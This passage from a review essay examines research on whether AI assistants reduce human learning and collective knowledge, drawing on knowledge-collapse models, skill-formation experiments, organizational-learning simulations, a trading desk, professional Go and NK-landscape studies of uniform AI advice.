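| 1 | 46% | 89% | 85% | 76% |
| 2 | 22% | 82% | 92% | 76% |
| 3 | 11% | 75% | 96% | 72% |
| 5 | 2% | 58% | 99% | 58% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 26% | over 99% | 26% |

Decisions get better at first, then worse. Early on, the advice corrects many mistakes about individual cases. Later, hardly any of those mistakes remain, but the stock of general knowledge keeps shrinking, and each further loss does more harm because so little is left. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare eventually falls as AI becomes more accurate, under a mild condition on what people initially know about their own case. For some parameter values, it falls from the start.

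The last row also shows how much the result depends on the assumption that AI tells people about their own case and nothing about the general question. An engineer whose assistant names the right part more than 99 percent of the time still fails in three repairs out of four, because she no longer understands pumps. In practice, she could replace the part and the pump would run. Much real advice already includes the general knowledge. The model fits best where a person has to interpret the advice, defend it to someone or notice when it doesn't apply.

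### Why pooling always helps here

In the model, better pooling of what people discover always raises welfare. The same effort adds more to the stock of shared knowledge, and a larger stock gives people more reason to make an effort. Better pooling also lowers the threshold below which a community's shared knowledge drifts to zero.

But enlarging the pool only slowly raises the accuracy at which collapse becomes certain. In a very large community with an elasticity of 5, raising that accuracy by one unit takes a pool about twelve times as large. Acemoglu and colleagues also let the AI itself improve the pooling. In the example in the table, pooling would have to grow by about 65 percent for each extra unit of accuracy to keep the stock from eventually vanishing.

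This support for pooling is compatible with Kane and Alavi's simulations, in which shared databases made members alike, because the two models pool different things. Kane and Alavi's databases spread beliefs, which replaced the ones people already had. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people pool evidence, and every generation collects its own from reality, with errors independent of everyone else's, so variety can't run out. This suggests that a company is safer sharing what engineers found when they opened the pumps than sharing the official diagnosis, although neither model tests that comparison.

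### A moratorium, then a cap

In the model, AI does harm only by being accurate enough to discourage learning, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who adds random noise to its recommendations. Where effort is elastic enough for the trap to exist, they derive a two-phase policy. The regulator first suppresses AI advice completely, so that people investigate for themselves again and the stock of general knowledge recovers. Once the stock is safely above the threshold, the regulator allows AI again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that is best in the long run. The cap has no effect if the available AI is already less accurate than that.

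*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), an MIT Stone Center summary for policymakers, describes the two-phase policy as necessary in general. But in the paper itself, a society that still has plenty of general knowledge can skip the moratorium, and one that has already sunk below the threshold that exists without any AI can't save itself with one. The proof also ranks policies by their average welfare over an infinite future, so it gives no weight to losses during a moratorium of any finite length, such as the harm to patients who might go five years without good medical advice.

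Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that anyone could enforce a cap on AI accuracy. Developers have no reason to make their products worse, accuracy has too many dimensions for a rule to specify, and countries would struggle to check on one another. They consider limits within single professions more realistic, and better pooling of knowledge more promising than either. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, also favours pooling, through public institutions that verify and share knowledge. He thinks markets make the problem worse because they pay for private predictions and reward people too little for checking public claims.

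### People who would keep learning anyway

Everyone in the model is alike, lives for one period and makes an effort only for their own case. Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that human societies have never worked like this. Anthropologists have argued that people evolved long lives partly because grandmothers past childbearing age helped provide for the young and passed on what they knew. A senior engineer who trains apprentices plays a similar part. AI gives her no reason to stop training them, because she isn't doing it for the reward that AI takes away.

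Robbins is right about the mathematics. People who are committed to learning add a fixed amount to E, so zero knowledge is no longer a resting point. They may also matter more than the objection claims. In the example in the table, suppose one person in ten keeps learning as much as everyone did before AI, and the other nine stop. The community would still be right about the general question 74 percent of the time. With advice of accuracy 10, people would then also get 74 percent of decisions right, compared with 68 percent without AI and 26 percent if nobody is committed to learning.

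Today's senior engineers acquired their judgment by doing the investigations that an assistant now makes unnecessary. If juniors skip that work, the company will have no one with the same judgment to replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a related model by Enrique Ide, in which automating entry-level tasks interrupts the passing of unwritten knowledge from experts to novices.

AI might also add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi say the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI contributes none, and point to AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are now available to every biologist. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension, where AI supplies a constant flow of new general knowledge. The stock then never reaches zero, but it still shrinks as AI's advice gets more accurate. Their conclusion would reverse if AI's contribution grew with its accuracy,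 and fast enough to outweigh the lost human effort. Kallel and El Louadi also suggest that AI could make each hour of human effort more productive, for instance by helping a developer turn a one-off fix into documentation that others can use.

The problem in the model arises because nobody pays people for what their learning is worth to others. An employer, unlike an economy as a whole, can do so. It can give engineers time to take failed pumps apart, make write-ups part of the job and promote those whose findings colleagues use. On the figures above, it might not have to pay many engineers to do this. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves expect mandatory training, as in medicine, to make effort less elastic.

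But an employer can't easily see how much effort its employees make, and an engineer paid to write reports can ask the assistant to write them. Some of what she learns will leave with her or help competitors, so a firm still has reason to pay for less learning than would be good for its industry. A firm also pools the findings of fewer people than an economy does, which makes it more fragile in the model, although it can bring in general knowledge through hiring and textbooks. Overall, a single firm seems less likely to collapse than the model's economy if it notices the problem, but it may not notice because its results improve at first.

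### Whether people learn less with an assistant

Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how sharply people cut their effort when AI advice improves, although Kallel and El Louadi say the model depends critically on this response. Other models do not estimate it either. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes one by Baumann and colleagues in which people choose between effort and a generative model that becomes less useful the more they use it, and welfare can fall below its pre-AI level. Researchers have studied the question indirectly, by letting people work with an assistant and then taking it away.

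*The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when people lose machine-learning advice, before today's chatbots existed. In an online experiment, 291 participants made repeated investment decisions using tips from four experts, whose reliability followed a hidden pattern that participants could learn. About half also saw predictions from a machine-learning model that was right roughly 85 percent of the time. Participants with the predictions made the best choice 71.7 percent of the time, against 60.2 percent for those without. Halfway through, the predictions stopped without warning. After that, the participants who had relied on them made the best choice 61.9 percent of the time, against 65.1 percent for the others.

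The loss was much smaller than the earlier gain and had nearly disappeared by the last round, so in this case people could catch up on the learning they had missed. But while they had the predictions, they followed them more and more without getting better at spotting the wrong ones. Those who happened to see the model get its first prediction wrong relied on it less, and after it was withdrawn they did about as well as people who had never had it.

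*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment that more closely resembles learning on the job. In it, 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python programming library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, the assisted group scored about 50 percent and the others about 67 percent, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because developers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

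The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, although all 26 who had it finished both tasks and four of those without it did not. Some spent up to eleven minutes composing questions. The twelve developers who relied on the assistant to write or repair their code averaged under 40 percent on the quiz, while the twelve who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged 65 percent or more. The developers chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect keener learners asking better questions, and the groups compared had only two to seven people each. The quiz also followed immediately, so it did not measure what anyone remembered a month later.

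Shen and Tamkin expected the loss to be greater with coding agents, which edit a program directly and leave the user less to think about. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared such an agent with a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, using 54 computer science students who were asked to build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but understood their own code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When both groups then had to extend their programs without the agent, the students who had used it did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. This resembles the trade-off in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where the immediate benefit of AI help can nearly offset the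 later harm from knowing less, for a while.

These trials measure knowledge, but the model is about effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring effort by letting people skip problems. Across three experiments with 1,222 participants, some had an AI assistant for most of a short session and then lost it. In the first experiment, on fractions, former AI users solved 57 percent of the final problems and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the way they excluded weak participants probably exaggerated the difference. In the second experiment, which had a proper pretest, former AI users solved 71 percent and the control group 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

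Within the second experiment's AI group, the 61 percent who mainly asked for answers did worst. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints or clarification. Here too, people chose how to use the assistant. Their pay did not depend on correct answers, so the study shows how people behave when little is at stake, whereas an engineer with a hospital waiting for its pump has much more at stake.

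Other trials found that people learned more with AI. In *When AI performs, what remains?*, Contractor and Reyes had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those with ordinary generative AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on later tests taken without it, and the advantage was still there a week later. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students, unrestricted access to GPT-4 lowered later exam results by 17 percent, but a version that gave hints largely avoided the loss. So AI doesn't always replace the effort that produces learning, and a model that treats the two as pure substitutes doesn't account for these cases.

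There is less evidence from people doing their real jobs. The same review reports a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. An AI drafting assistant improved juniors' work more than seniors' while they had it. On a later task without AI, the lasting benefit was concentrated among the seniors. The juniors, whom a firm most needs to train, had not become worse, but they showed no gain on average. Endoscopists at several centres found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using an AI detection system, and in 22.4 percent of those done without it afterwards. That comparison was observational, so other changes may explain the drop, and the system was not generative.

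All these studies examine what the user learned. The model's more distinctive claim is that colleagues and successors also learn less, because less knowledge reaches the shared stock. *When AI performs, what remains?* treats the collapse of that stock as a theoretical possibility that nobody has observed in an organization. The best-known sign that people are sharing less comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a finding by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that the number of questions there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT appeared.

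Developers' own accounts only partly support this case. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) describes a survey in which developers said that when they program with AI, they search documentation and forums much less and talk problems through with peers less, but solve hard problems on their own about as often as before. If that is accurate, sharing has declined but effort has not, and a company could make up for much of the decline by collecting what its people find out. Kallel and El Louadi add that some of the reasoning missing from Stack Overflow may have moved into private chats, where the next programmer with the same problem can't read it.

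## The case that AI can do the exploring or widen it

Even if employees explore less because they have an assistant, their organization may still learn as much as before if AI does some of the exploring or makes it cheaper. *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration* (2026) argues that companies first used AI mainly to automate work and cut costs, but that generative AI has moved them toward exploration by letting them build prototypes and run experiments digitally at scale. The medical-device company might compare fifty designs for a seal in software before it makes one.

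In March's model, newcomers helped the organization because their beliefs did not come from the organizational code. An AI system that forms its beliefs from separate evidence might have the same effect without anyone having to leave.

### Machine learners in March's simulation

Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, added machine-learning systems to March's model. According to the summary in Zhang (2023), *Multi-agent modeling and analysis of the knowledge learning*, the machine learners accept knowledge from people, learn independently, and keep adding what they have learned to the organization's knowledge, which therefore no longer depends on its human members alone. People can also adjust the machines, which Sturm and colleagues call reconfiguration.

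When the machines were good at learning from the start, the organization needed less human exploration. Human exploration in these models means learning slowly from the code, so fast learning did much less harm. Even if every engineer believed the manual and blamed the sensor, a system that learns from repair records could still identify the worn seal. Sturm and colleagues conclude that with such systems people could learn at whatever pace they prefer, and that companies should consider moving some of their research money into setting them up.

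People's adjustments to the machines mostly helped, but how much depended on how people learned and how capable the machines were at the start.

| Machines' initial ability to learn | When people learn fast from the code | When people learn slowly from the code |
|---|---|---|
| Low | More adjustment helps, but by less and less | More adjustment helps, and by more and more |
| High | More adjustment has a weaker and weaker effect | Adjustment helps up to a point, then does harm |

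Harm arises when independent-minded people heavily adjust capable machines. This is probably because slow learners keep their errors as well as their insights, so constant adjustment replaces good machine beliefs with worse human ones. Even so, Sturm and colleagues found that organizations needed at least moderate adjustment to reach high levels of knowledge. They recommend involving experts in the problem, because an IT department alone would not understand it well enough.

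The third finding is that capable machines reduced an organization's need to keep replacing people in a changing world. Without that turnover, the organization in March's model eventually lost all its knowledge. The machines helped by quickly turning the beliefs of knowledgeable people into organizational knowledge, and they helped more when the world changed faster. But they took a large investment to set up, and they helped only if people kept exploring.

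This last condition limits the first finding considerably. Machines could relieve people of exploring as long as reality stayed fixed, but few companies operate in a fixed reality. Once reality changed, the organization again needed people who did not simply adopt the code.

### What the simulation assumes about the machines

The simulated machines learn on their own, and the organization can adjust them at will. Sturm (2023), in *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, describes the kind of machine learning behind this assumption. People choose one narrow problem, set a goal and select the data for the system. Within those limits, the system can find patterns across more cases than any employee could remember, but it doesn't take into account anything outside them, however relevant.

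A general-purpose language model has nearly the opposite strengths to the systems that Sturm describes. Its training text covers pumps, rubber, cleaning chemicals and much else, so it may suggest a cause that nobody at the company thought to record. That breadth is an advantage for exploration.

But a language model's information about this company's pumps comes from text. If much of that text repeats the official diagnosis, the model's agreement with the manual adds no new evidence. A system that had learned from thousands of repairs might contradict the manual. The simulated machines also add what they learn to the organization's knowledge, while a good suggestion in an engineer's private chat helps only her unless she shares it. And a company that rents a model can change the model's instructions and the documents it uses, but usually has less control over what the model has learned than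 Sturm and colleagues' simulated organization has over its machines.

A company can build some of the missing connections. The design in *Knowledge Activation* gives AI agents more freedom where a failure would do little harm, and relies on groups of staff to turn successful solutions into new packages for other agents. The company would come closer to the simulation if it also added repair results to the records the agents consult, but not if it only gave everyone a chatbot.

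### A trading desk where people and a machine taught each other

At one real company, results improved after people and a learning system began to learn from each other. Sturm, Koppe and colleagues (2021), in *The Case of Human-Machine Trading as Bilateral Organizational Learning*, studied a trading desk at Allianz Global Investors, which manages more than 500 billion euros. When a portfolio manager orders futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price), a trader tries to get a good price by picking one of more than 190 trading algorithms. These are fixed sets of rules from outside brokers for the price, size and timing of trades.

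In 2020 the firm introduced a machine-learning system that did this job on its own. It chose among 22 algorithms that the traders had selected, and it had four measurements of the market: the order's likely impact, the gap between buying and selling prices, how much prices were fluctuating, and how often others were trading. After each trade, it compared the price with a benchmark and updated its estimate of how well the algorithm it had used performs under those conditions. By the time of the study, it had learned from 5,493 of its own trades and about a thousand made by people.

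From February 19, 2021, the system also showed traders a chart of each algorithm's expected performance whenever they took on an order. Traders chose what the system would have advised in 5.3 percent of trades during the 56 business days before the change, and in 34 percent during the 40 business days after it. Trades tended to perform better the closer the trader's choice was to the advice.

Yet the system traded no better on average than the people it advised. Sturm and colleagues explain this by how the traders used the advice. They followed it more often in easy, frequent situations, where it gave them a fairly safe way to try something other than their usual choice. In difficult and rare situations, they followed it less and used the chart partly to see what the firm had not yet tried.

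The traders' varied choices also gave the machine better training data. They used a wider range of algorithms than it recommended, and retraining it on their trades changed its advice. In simple situations, it switched its main recommendation from one algorithm to another and added two more for certain conditions. If the traders had always followed its advice, their trades would have provided less new information.

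The desk's overall performance rose by a small but statistically significant amount. The study's test statistics imply that a trade picked at random from the later period would beat one from the earlier period about 52.5 percent of the time (no change would give 50 percent). Small improvements are worth a lot of money at this scale. But the study had no comparison desk without the advice, so a change in the markets could explain some of the improvement. One author also worked as a trader at the firm and helped introduce the system.

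The case is better evidence that AI can guide people's exploration than that it can explore in their place. People did most of the exploring, and the AI could never have found a use for the algorithms that the traders left out. Giving it more of the trades could have made the desk less inventive.

The rise from 5 to 34 percent also means that the traders and the machine were becoming more alike. Sturm presents this as a dilemma for managers, because sharing knowledge between people and machines helps only while their knowledge differs, and sharing reduces the difference. Forty business days is too short a period to show whether the benefit would run out.

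### What happened to professional Go

Go offers a much longer record of how experts respond to a machine better than they are. In this board game, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and by 2017 players could study with other superhuman programs.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used one of these programs, KataGo, to grade more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. A move's score is 100 minus the number of percentage points by which it lowers the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. The scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply.

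Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves differ from every earlier game in their database. As the database grows, this move should come later in the game, and for decades it did. After superhuman AI programs appeared, it began to come earlier. These novel moves also improved. The table gives average scores relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI, adjusted for differences between players and stages of the game.

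| Type of move | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| First departure from all earlier games | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

A move that departed from known play used to reduce a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points compared with other moves. Afterward, it reduced that chance by only about 0.1 points.

Shin and colleagues found several signs that the players did more than memorize the programs' moves. About 60 percent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that point 99 percent of games no longer match any recorded game, so a player can't have memorized the position. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's line. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the pre-2016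 record, so that moves discovered by a program would no longer count as new, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

More recent work shows a lasting change in professional Go. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension, the extent to which the fate of one part of the board depends on others. They used KataGo to predict who would end up controlling each point, added a stone at random and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas shifted together. Tension in professional games rose after AlphaGo's victory, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since settled above its earlier level. Among ordinary players, tension falls as skill rises, so general improvement can't explain the increase among professionals.

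AlphaGo can't have started the rise in tension, though, because it began around 2008, when Go programs were still much weaker than the best players. Professionals also still make more mistakes as unresolved fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low.

Earlier studies that Cerioli and colleagues cite found that exposure to AI also led board-game players to converge on fewer patterns. Professional Go openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilized. Convergence is compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because games can combine the same few corner patterns in different orders, and each whole sequence still counts as new. In March's terms, Go resembles an organization that learned a great deal from an extremely knowledgeable newcomer, changed many of its beliefs and then settled down again.

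What AlphaGo's successors learned was also unusually independent of human play. They mastered the game by playing against themselves, without learning from human games, so they did not inherit professionals' habits. A player can also have a program evaluate an unusual idea at home before risking it in a tournament, whereas an engineer with an unusual idea about pumps has no comparable way to test it.

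### What AI discovered in mathematics in 2026

AI systems have made important discoveries that experts had looked for and missed. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Erdős had proposed that as points are added to a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof.

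By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. This long-standing conjecture is about functions that take in several numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a function stretches or shrinks the space around every point by the same nonzero factor, another function of the same kind can always undo it.

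The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The search must therefore have been good at choosing where to look, rather than just fast. Ghafouri's argument that AI output is pulled toward what is common may hold for much everyday use, but that pull can't limit everything AI produces.

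The first part of Tao's comment explains why such a success may be hard to repeat inside a company. When answers can be checked quickly, a system can make thousands of bad attempts and lose little more than computing time, as long as it eventually makes a good one. Mathematicians can then accept the result without trusting the system that found it. But an engineer who wants to know whether a new seal will last three years needs three years, or a faster test she has reason to trust. A hospital can't try a thousand treatments on its patients and keep the best one, and a company that launches the wrong product may not be able to afford to launch another.

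Some business problems are much closer to mathematics than these. Programmers can run code against a set of tests, and the Allianz desk received a noisy score for every trade. AI will probably take over exploration sooner in that kind of work than in work that has to be tested on customers or patients. Digital prototypes could extend AI exploration to more kinds of work, but only where the simulation accurately predicts how the real product behaves. If the company's software contains the same error about seals as its manual, fifty designs tested in software will all share that error.

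### More ideas than people can test

Scientists already report that AI is changing the balance between having ideas and testing them. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

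These are the scientists' own impressions, and a longer backlog is not necessarily bad. A scientist who tests as many hypotheses as before but has more to choose from may be better off. Scientists whose backlog shrank may be using AI to test ideas faster or to rule out weak ones. Still, a hypothesis adds nothing to knowledge until someone tests it, and research could narrow if scientists pick only the safest ideas from a longer list.

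How much a longer list of ideas helps depends on how well people can judge them before testing. Suppose a company can test ten ideas a year, and AI increases the number of candidates from 20 to 200. The ideas' true values follow a bell curve, and the company tests the ten that look best. The table shows the average value of the tested ideas, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Correlation between how good an idea looks and how good it is | Best-looking 10 of 20 | Best-looking 10 of 200 |
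|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 1.22 |

If advance judgments of ideas have even a fairly weak correlation of 0.3 with their actual value, increasing the candidates from 20 to 200 makes the tested ideas more than two and a half times as valuable. AI can therefore help the company even if it never runs an additional test. If nobody can tell good ideas from bad ones in advance, the extra 180 candidates add no value.

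People are probably worst at judging the ideas least like anything they have tried, which are the ideas exploration is meant to find. Experience with seals helps an engineer rank twenty variations on the current seal, but it helps her less in judging a pump that needs no seal. She could ask the assistant to do the ranking, and the mathematical discoveries suggest that AI can sometimes choose very well where to look. But to find out whether the assistant was right about pumps, the company would have to build some of the designs it ranked low as well as those it ranked high.

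That affects where a company should spend its money. Sturm and colleagues' simulation supports investing in the initial set-up of machine learners, which makes sense if the machines can learn what is true from data the company already has. The scientists' backlog suggests that the data for many questions do not exist yet and someone has to run the test. If the assistant saves engineers several hours a week each, the company could have them spend some of that time opening failed pumps, or send them on more service calls, which would bring in money sooner.

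## The case that the effect depends on the task and on how the advice is given

In March's model, each belief is right or wrong independently of the others. If worn seals make pumps stop, knowing this helps the company whatever it believes about the other twenty-nine questions. In much real work, however, the value of one choice depends on others. A hospital that cleans its pumps with steam might need hard seals because steam would ruin soft ones, but hard seals might leak in a hospital that uses cold disinfectant. Advice to fit hard seals would then help only the first hospital.

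Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated problems of this kind in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. They conclude that the same AI system can help a community or hold it back. The outcome depends on how the choices are linked, how often people ask for advice, how much they can work out for themselves, and whether the advice takes account of their situation.

### Copying half of a good solution

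The simulation uses an NK landscape, a type of model that Stuart Kauffman and Simon Levin introduced in 1987 to study evolution and that management researchers later adopted. N is the number of choices, each with two options. Every choice contributes a value between 0 and 1, which depends on the option taken and on the options taken for K other choices. The computer draws these values at random. The overall score, called fitness, is their average:

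f = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

If K is 0, anyone can find the best solution by improving one choice at a time. With a higher K, changing one choice also changes how much other choices contribute. The smallest example has two choices that depend on each other, so N is 2 and K is 1. The values in the table are invented.

| Seal | Cleaning | Seal's contribution | Cleaning's contribution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
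| Soft | Cold | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Soft | Steam | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hard | Cold | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hard | Steam | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose a hospital uses soft seals and cold cleaning, and scores 0.6. The most successful hospital uses hard seals and steam, and scores 0.9. If the first hospital copies only the seal, its score drops to 0.4. Copying both choices would raise its score to 0.9, but it will never get there by trying one change at a time and keeping only those that help, because either change alone lowers the score. Modelers call such a position a local peak.

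An assistant that knows about seals but not about cleaning would recommend only half of the winning solution. Long before AI, companies also adopted partial solutions by finding the top performer and copying some of its practices. Posen et al. (2020) call this "copy-the-best" in *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies*.

Partial copying can also help a firm that has time to recover, even when the copied practice doesn't fit. Csaszar and Siggelkow (2010), in *How Much to Copy?*, simulated five firms with twelve practices each. A firm improved one practice at a time until it got stuck, then copied some practices from the best firm. When the practices had few links between them, copying more of them gave better results after 10 periods. By period 100, copying just one or two at a time had brought a large gain, because it gave stuck firms a new starting point from which they could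 improve again.

### Monocultures in science

Scientists who use AI tools might copy half a solution without realizing it. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that some methods, questions and viewpoints could crowd out the alternatives, so that scientists "produce more but understand less."

Messeri and Crockett, as Fazelpour and colleagues explain, distinguish a monoculture of knowers, in which the people doing science have similar standpoints, from a monoculture of knowing, in which they do science in similar ways. AI tools could lead to a monoculture of knowing by favoring quantitative methods that seem to work anywhere but leave out local detail. A tool also contains its developers' decisions about how to pose a question or rank results, and a team short of money or expertise may adopt these without noticing.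 Its members may then have what Messeri and Crockett call an "illusion of exploratory breadth," thinking they are considering every plausible hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tool.

The argument about a monoculture of knowing concerns what could happen. However, a later analysis of 41.3 million papers, described in UChicago Data Science Institute's *New Research Shows How AI Tools Are Expanding Individual Capabilities*, found that the range of topics was somewhat narrower where scientists adopted AI. Fazelpour and colleagues built their simulation to find out when such a monoculture would do harm.

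### A hundred teams with twenty choices

In the simulation, 100 research teams face the same twenty choices, and each choice depends on nine others. For teams developing a drug, the choices might include which machine-learning model to use, which animals to test on and how to involve patients. The AI system can advise on ten of the twenty. Each team also has the expertise to experiment with some choices on its own. In the main runs, these are ten choices drawn at random for each team.

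Teams start with random choices and always know their own score. In every round, a team has a 10 percent chance of copying all twenty choices of the most successful team it is in contact with. Otherwise it either asks the AI system or explores by changing one choice within its expertise. In either case, it keeps the change only if its score goes up, and the round ends even if it rejects the change.

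The rate of AI use is the share of those remaining rounds that teams spend asking the AI, and it ranges from 12.5 to 87.5 percent. A team explores in about 79 of every 100 rounds at the lowest rate and about 11 at the highest.

The basic AI system gives everyone the same advice. Among the choices it covers, it recommends the ten that the best-performing team is using. Because this advice contains only what some team has already found, the system resembles a company's best-practice database more than a chatbot trained on outside text. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times on fresh landscapes and compared the results with those of otherwise identical communities without AI.

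### How separable the problem is

Modularity is the degree to which a problem splits into parts that can be solved separately. Khodzhimatov, Leitner and Wall (2024), following Baldwin and Clark, apply the term to how far an organization can divide its tasks into smaller ones. In this simulation, the two parts are the ten choices the AI system covers and the ten it doesn't. For each part, modularity is

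ρ = links inside the part / (links inside the part + links to the other part)

Each choice also counts as linked to itself, so in the main runs every choice has ten links. In the hospital example, the seal depends on itself and on the cleaning, which gives a modularity of 0.5. Fazelpour and colleagues tested values from 0.6 to 1, reasoning that scientific problems are generally somewhat modular.

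Two problems with the same K have equally many links but can differ in modularity, which is how few of those links cross the boundary of what the AI system covers. The crossing links make copied advice unreliable. When a team copies the leader's ten choices, each choice keeps the value it had for the leader only if the two teams also agree on every outside choice it depends on. Otherwise its value is a new random draw. The table shows how likely the teams are to agree if each choice has the average number of crossing links and the team's other ten choices are still random.

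| Modularity | Links inside the part | Links to the other part | Chance that a copied choice keeps its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |

The odds improve during a run because teams also copy each other and their other choices become more alike. But the table shows that just a few crossing links can spoil good advice.

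### When the same advice helps everyone

Uniform advice reliably raised the community's final average score when modularity was at least 0.8 and teams asked for it at low to moderate rates. With modularity of 0.7 or less, it made little difference at best, and at high rates of use it lowered the score.

Uniform advice reduced variety in every setting, by about 25 percent on average. Fazelpour and colleagues measured variety by counting the choices on which each pair of teams differed, averaging across pairs and adding up the averages over all rounds. Nearly every community, with or without AI, ended with all its teams using one solution, much as March's organizations ended in complete agreement. The measure therefore reflects how much variety there was before teams converged and how long it lasted.

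The loss of variety was greatest on highly modular problems, where the advice helped most. Teams there had good reason to become alike, because a better solution to half the problem was better for every team. On less modular problems, variety fell by less, but scores stagnated or got worse. A company that finds its engineers thinking more alike therefore can't conclude from this alone that it is learning less. Wu and O'Connor (2022) note in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever preserves variety can also delay agreement on a theory that works.

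Early results did not reliably predict later ones. In the first tenth of the rounds, communities with uniform advice were well ahead, by more than 20 percent on fully modular problems according to an earlier version of the paper by Fazelpour and colleagues. Teams with little expertise of their own, who could explore only five of the twenty choices, kept a small advantage to the end. Teams with more expertise, who could explore fifteen, often finished worse off than teams without AI. A company that tried an assistant for a few months might see the same early gain with either kind of team.

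Broad expertise made the advice less valuable because these teams could already cover most of the problem between them and had more variety to lose. But the simulation keeps expertise fixed. If relying on an assistant also makes people learn less, as Acemoglu and colleagues fear, a company of experts could slowly become one whose staff need uniform advice, and the assistant would seem more useful each year partly because the staff knew less.

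### Too much agreement and too many wasted rounds

Fazelpour and colleagues identify two ways uniform advice does harm. One occurs when the advice fits and teams adopt it too readily. One team finds a good solution for the ten covered choices, the others copy it, and the community settles there before anyone has found a better one. This premature convergence also appeared in earlier network simulations when members copied their peers too often. It explains why the benefit of uniform advice shrank steadily as use increased, even on highly modular problems.

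On less modular problems, the advice often doesn't suit the team that asks for it. The team sees that the leader's choices would lower its own score, so it rejects them and loses only a round it could have used to explore. When this happens to many teams over many rounds, the community makes fewer discoveries, and teams that look to their peers find less worth copying.

Both problems can arise even when teams don't defer to the advice. Each simulated team tests the advice immediately and without error, and rejects it unless it helps. A simulated version of the hospital with cold cleaning would therefore never install the hard seals, but a real hospital might install them and discover the leaks a year later. Fazelpour and colleagues accept that misleading advice probably does far more harm in practice than in their model.

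The simulated teams can leave a local peak only when a change immediately improves their score, so they miss the benefit that Csaszar and Siggelkow found in copying mistakes. A real team that tried poorly fitting advice and then adapted the rest of its work to it might end up performing better, so the simulation may be too pessimistic in this respect.

### Random and tailored advice

Fazelpour and colleagues also tested two changes to the advice. Each time someone asks, the random system picks a team from the top tenth of performers and recommends that team's ten choices. The tailored system uses all twenty of the asker's choices to recommend the one change, among the ten choices it covers, that would raise the asker's score the most.

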